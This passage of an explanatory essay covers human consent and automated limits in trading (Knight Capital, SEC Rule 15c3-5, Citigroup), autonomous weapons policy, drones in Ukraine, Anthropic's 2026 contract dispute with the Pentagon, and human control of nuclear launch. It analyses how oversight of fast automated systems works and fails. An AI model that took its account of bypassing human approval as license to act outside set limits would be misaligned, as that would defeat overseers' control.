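Trading programs react to new prices within microseconds, or millionths of a second. Suppose news raises the value of a share from $10.00 to $10.05 while somebody is still offering to sell at $10.00. The first buyer to respond gains five cents a share, and everyone else gains nothing. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react, and in that time a program that takes 10 microseconds per order could place 25,000 of them. The supervised firm in the earlier arithmetic of delay finished its job late but still got paid, whereas a late order here is worthless. (Someone buying shares to keep for ten years can still confirm the order by hand.)

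On August 1, 2012, a failure at Knight Capital, a large American brokerage, made the danger of letting programs trade alone obvious. The US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the failure to late July, when Knight incorrectly installed new code in its router, the program that sends orders to exchanges. The router still contained a defective function that Knight no longer meant to use. When the market opened, certain customer orders triggered that function, and the router did not register when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

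By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm.

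An approver would have found nothing wrong with the 212 customer orders, because the error came afterwards, in the router. Approving the 4 million orders it sent, at 30 seconds each, would have taken about 33,000 hours. Monitoring was possible but failed. Investment Executive notes that Knight's systems sent automated email alerts about the faulty code before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Staff then searched for the fault while the router kept trading.

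### Consent to the limits instead of the order

A rule that should have stopped the router was already in force. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange to check orders automatically. It works like this:

1. People at the broker set limits in advance, such as how much capital the firm will put at risk and how much credit each customer may use.
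2. A trading program sends an order, which must pass through the broker's controls before it reaches the exchange.
3. Software compares the order with the limits. As Courthouse News explains, it must block any order that exceeds the credit or capital thresholds or breaks a regulation that applies before entry. It must also deal with erroneous and duplicate orders, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.
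4. Customers can't raise the limits themselves, because the broker must keep what DFIN (2026), a compliance software vendor, describes as "direct and exclusive control" of them. Some brokers had previously let customers trade under the broker's identity without adequate checks.
5. At least once a year the broker reviews whether the controls work, and its chief executive certifies that they comply, as an SEC guide to the rule explains. Periodic tests of the controls are the basis for that signature, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the body that supervises American brokers.

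People therefore still consent, but to the limits, much as Maria did when she capped her agent's ticket purchase at €150. Limits suit trading because software can measure an order's size and price without understanding why anyone placed it. A numerical limit that separates harmless deletions from disastrous ones would be much harder to write.

Knight had a tool that monitored its risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the tool was not linked to order entry, so orders continued after the firm passed its capital thresholds. If these positions grew at a steady rate, a hard limit of $200 million on them would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds instead of 45 minutes.

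PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* reports the SEC's estimate that 500 brokers each spend about 160 hours a year complying with the rule, plus $20,500 on hardware and software. That comes to about $92,000 a year per broker and $46 million for the industry. Knight lost about ten times the industry's annual total in one morning. The estimate leaves out any profit that brokers lose because the checks slow their orders.

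### How well automated limits have worked

Brokers don't normally publish the orders their controls block, so most of the evidence comes from failures. Knight's failure points to a problem with enforcement, because the rule was in force but the firm had not built the controls it required. The SEC brought its first case under the rule only after Knight's loss. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. That was less than 3 percent of what the accident cost the firm, so the penalty added little incentive to be careful.

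Knight also bore the trading loss, so its share, s in the break-even condition, was close to 100 percent. That makes it a difficult case for those who expect liability to produce good checks. A firm can neglect even a danger that could ruin it if it underestimates how likely that danger is.

An error at Citigroup in London in May 2022 tested a human confirmation and automated limits on the same order. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Automated limits blocked $255 billion of it, or 57 percent. The trader dismissed a pop-up with 711 warnings without scrolling through them, which the system allowed. The confirmation therefore stopped none of the order, although a list that long is a very poor test of human attention. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.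 British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million and criticised the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole order.

Exchanges also have trading halts, which give people time to think when prices move too far. In the United States, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020. A halt stops everyone at once, so no trader loses to a faster one by waiting. Like Amodei's proposed waiting period, a halt ends whether or not anyone has given approval.

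Halts seem to help when a program has gone wrong or buyers have briefly disappeared. During the American "flash crash" of May 2010, a five-second pause in one futures market was enough for prices to stop falling and begin to recover. Halts can also backfire. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and dropped them after four trading days, because investors rushed to sell before the next halt could trap them.

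### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

Military policy has moved consent in much the same direction. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

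The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley within the next hour. The commander has judged the place, the time and the kind of target. That judgment could well be "appropriate" even though nobody approves the attack on a particular tank. The directive requires testing to give confidence that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. The commander's limits serve a similar purpose to a broker's, but software can measure the size of an order far more reliably than it can recognise a tank.

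The directive does require human approval, but for the weapon as a whole. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. These approvals happen a few times in a weapon's life, so they don't slow it down in combat.

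One of the exemptions from the senior review exists because of speed. It covers systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. Ten missiles flying at 300 metres a second would reach a ship from 15 kilometres away in 50 seconds. An approver who took 30 seconds over each missile would have answered only the first request by then.

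Critics object that the policy's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment," is too vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the 2023 version repeated an ambiguity from the 2012 one, and the Arms Control Association pointed out that the department had again left the phrase undefined. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds that people still can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The vagueness has probably helped the policy last, since commanders have little reason to fight a standard that can adapt to almost any weapon.

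Political pressure in 2026 was mostly to move faster. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports a presidential directive from June. In the autumn, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the first deadlines for setting it up. Congress has shown some interest in writing its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports a committee vote, which is only an early step toward a law.

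### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming gives both armies a more immediate reason to let weapons act alone. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching its video over a radio link, which jamming often cuts as the drone approaches its target. If a person had to consent at the last moment, the drone would have to abandon the attack. Many drones therefore carry software for the final stretch. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone keeps flying toward it after the link is gone.

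Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. Hitting ten targets takes about 67 drones at a 15 percent hit rate, but only about 13 at 75 percent. An army that gave up autonomous navigation while its rivals kept it would need about five times as many drones to hit the same number of targets, and pilots to fly them.

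The pilot still chooses the target before the strike here, but can no longer call it off if, for example, a civilian walks into view. Under the American directive, a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous, so it doesn't need the senior review. Bondar described fully autonomous warfare as still a goal in early 2025. But weapons can also carry out a longer plan alone. Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025 with drones hidden in trucks, and its security service said some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along a planned route.

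Jamming alone doesn't force an army to give up human control. Both sides also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, so a pilot can steer them until impact. The cable adds weight and can snag or break. It also doesn't ease the shortage of pilots, because each drone still needs a pilot for its whole flight. That shortage, and targets that move or hide within minutes, would favour autonomy even if every link worked.

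### A supplier that refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, shows what can happen when a supplier tries to keep AI out of fully autonomous weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

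On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He called its concerns understandable but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use emergency production powers to make it provide the models without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

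Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and the results conflict. In August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. It also found that Anthropic lacked the access to interfere with its models once the department had deployed them. But Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority accepted the department's argument that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail.

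On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

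The immediate stakes for human control may be smaller than the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military says humans make the final decisions when it uses AI there. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that better models could remove. The two sides were fighting mainly over who decides when AI is reliable enough.

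An AI supplier has little power to insist on human control of weapons. Anthropic's restriction existed only in the contract, and the company could not enforce it through the software or directly see how the department used the models. A bank can refuse a payment no matter which agent requests it, but the military controls its own weapons and can buy its AI elsewhere. The refusal was also expensive. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, which other suppliers will have noticed.

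### Nuclear weapons, where rivals kept the human

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They agreed on this even though the United States and China compete in nearly every other military use of AI.

Requiring a person to approve nuclear launches has almost no drawbacks in ordinary times. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the approver isn't worn down by frequent requests, and waiting for approval loses no daily business. A wrong decision could kill millions of people.

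Each country also benefits when its rival is careful, so neither government wants the other to save time by removing human approval. In trading, a firm often profits from another's error. When Knight's broken router traded at prices that were bad for Knight, whoever took the other side gained. But if a Chinese system launched missiles by mistake, Americans would die and the United States would probably retaliate.

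The reward for speed is smaller too, because both countries have second-strike forces, weapons that could survive an attack and be used afterwards, mainly missiles on submarines. A president who waits an hour to find out whether a warning is real can still order retaliation, whereas a trader who waits a second has lost the trade. But missiles in fixed silos might not survive, and an intercontinental missile takes only about 30 minutes to arrive, so a leader who wanted to launch them before they were hit might have ten minutes or less to decide. In the 1980s the Soviet Union feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond, so it built a partly automated system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible. By most accounts, even that system left the final launch to officers in a bunker.

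The agreement in Lima is weak evidence that rivals can agree to give up a military advantage, since neither side seems to have thought it was giving one up. The United States had already adopted the same policy on its own in 2022. A promise to require human approval for every drone strike would be much harder to honour, and each side would have more to gain by cheating.

The statement also provides no way to verify compliance. Neither country lets the other inspect the software in its nuclear command system, and an inspector couldn't be sure that nobody would change it the next day. The statement covers the decision to use the weapons but doesn't mention the systems that warn of an attack, so a leader could formally make the decision after ten minutes with an AI's mistaken assessment.

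In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. One of his reasons was that a real first strike would have involved far more than five. Petrov could overrule the system because he knew something about American strategy that was not part of the system's calculation. A leader whose intelligence, warnings and advice all came through similar AI models might have no such independent reason to doubt them.
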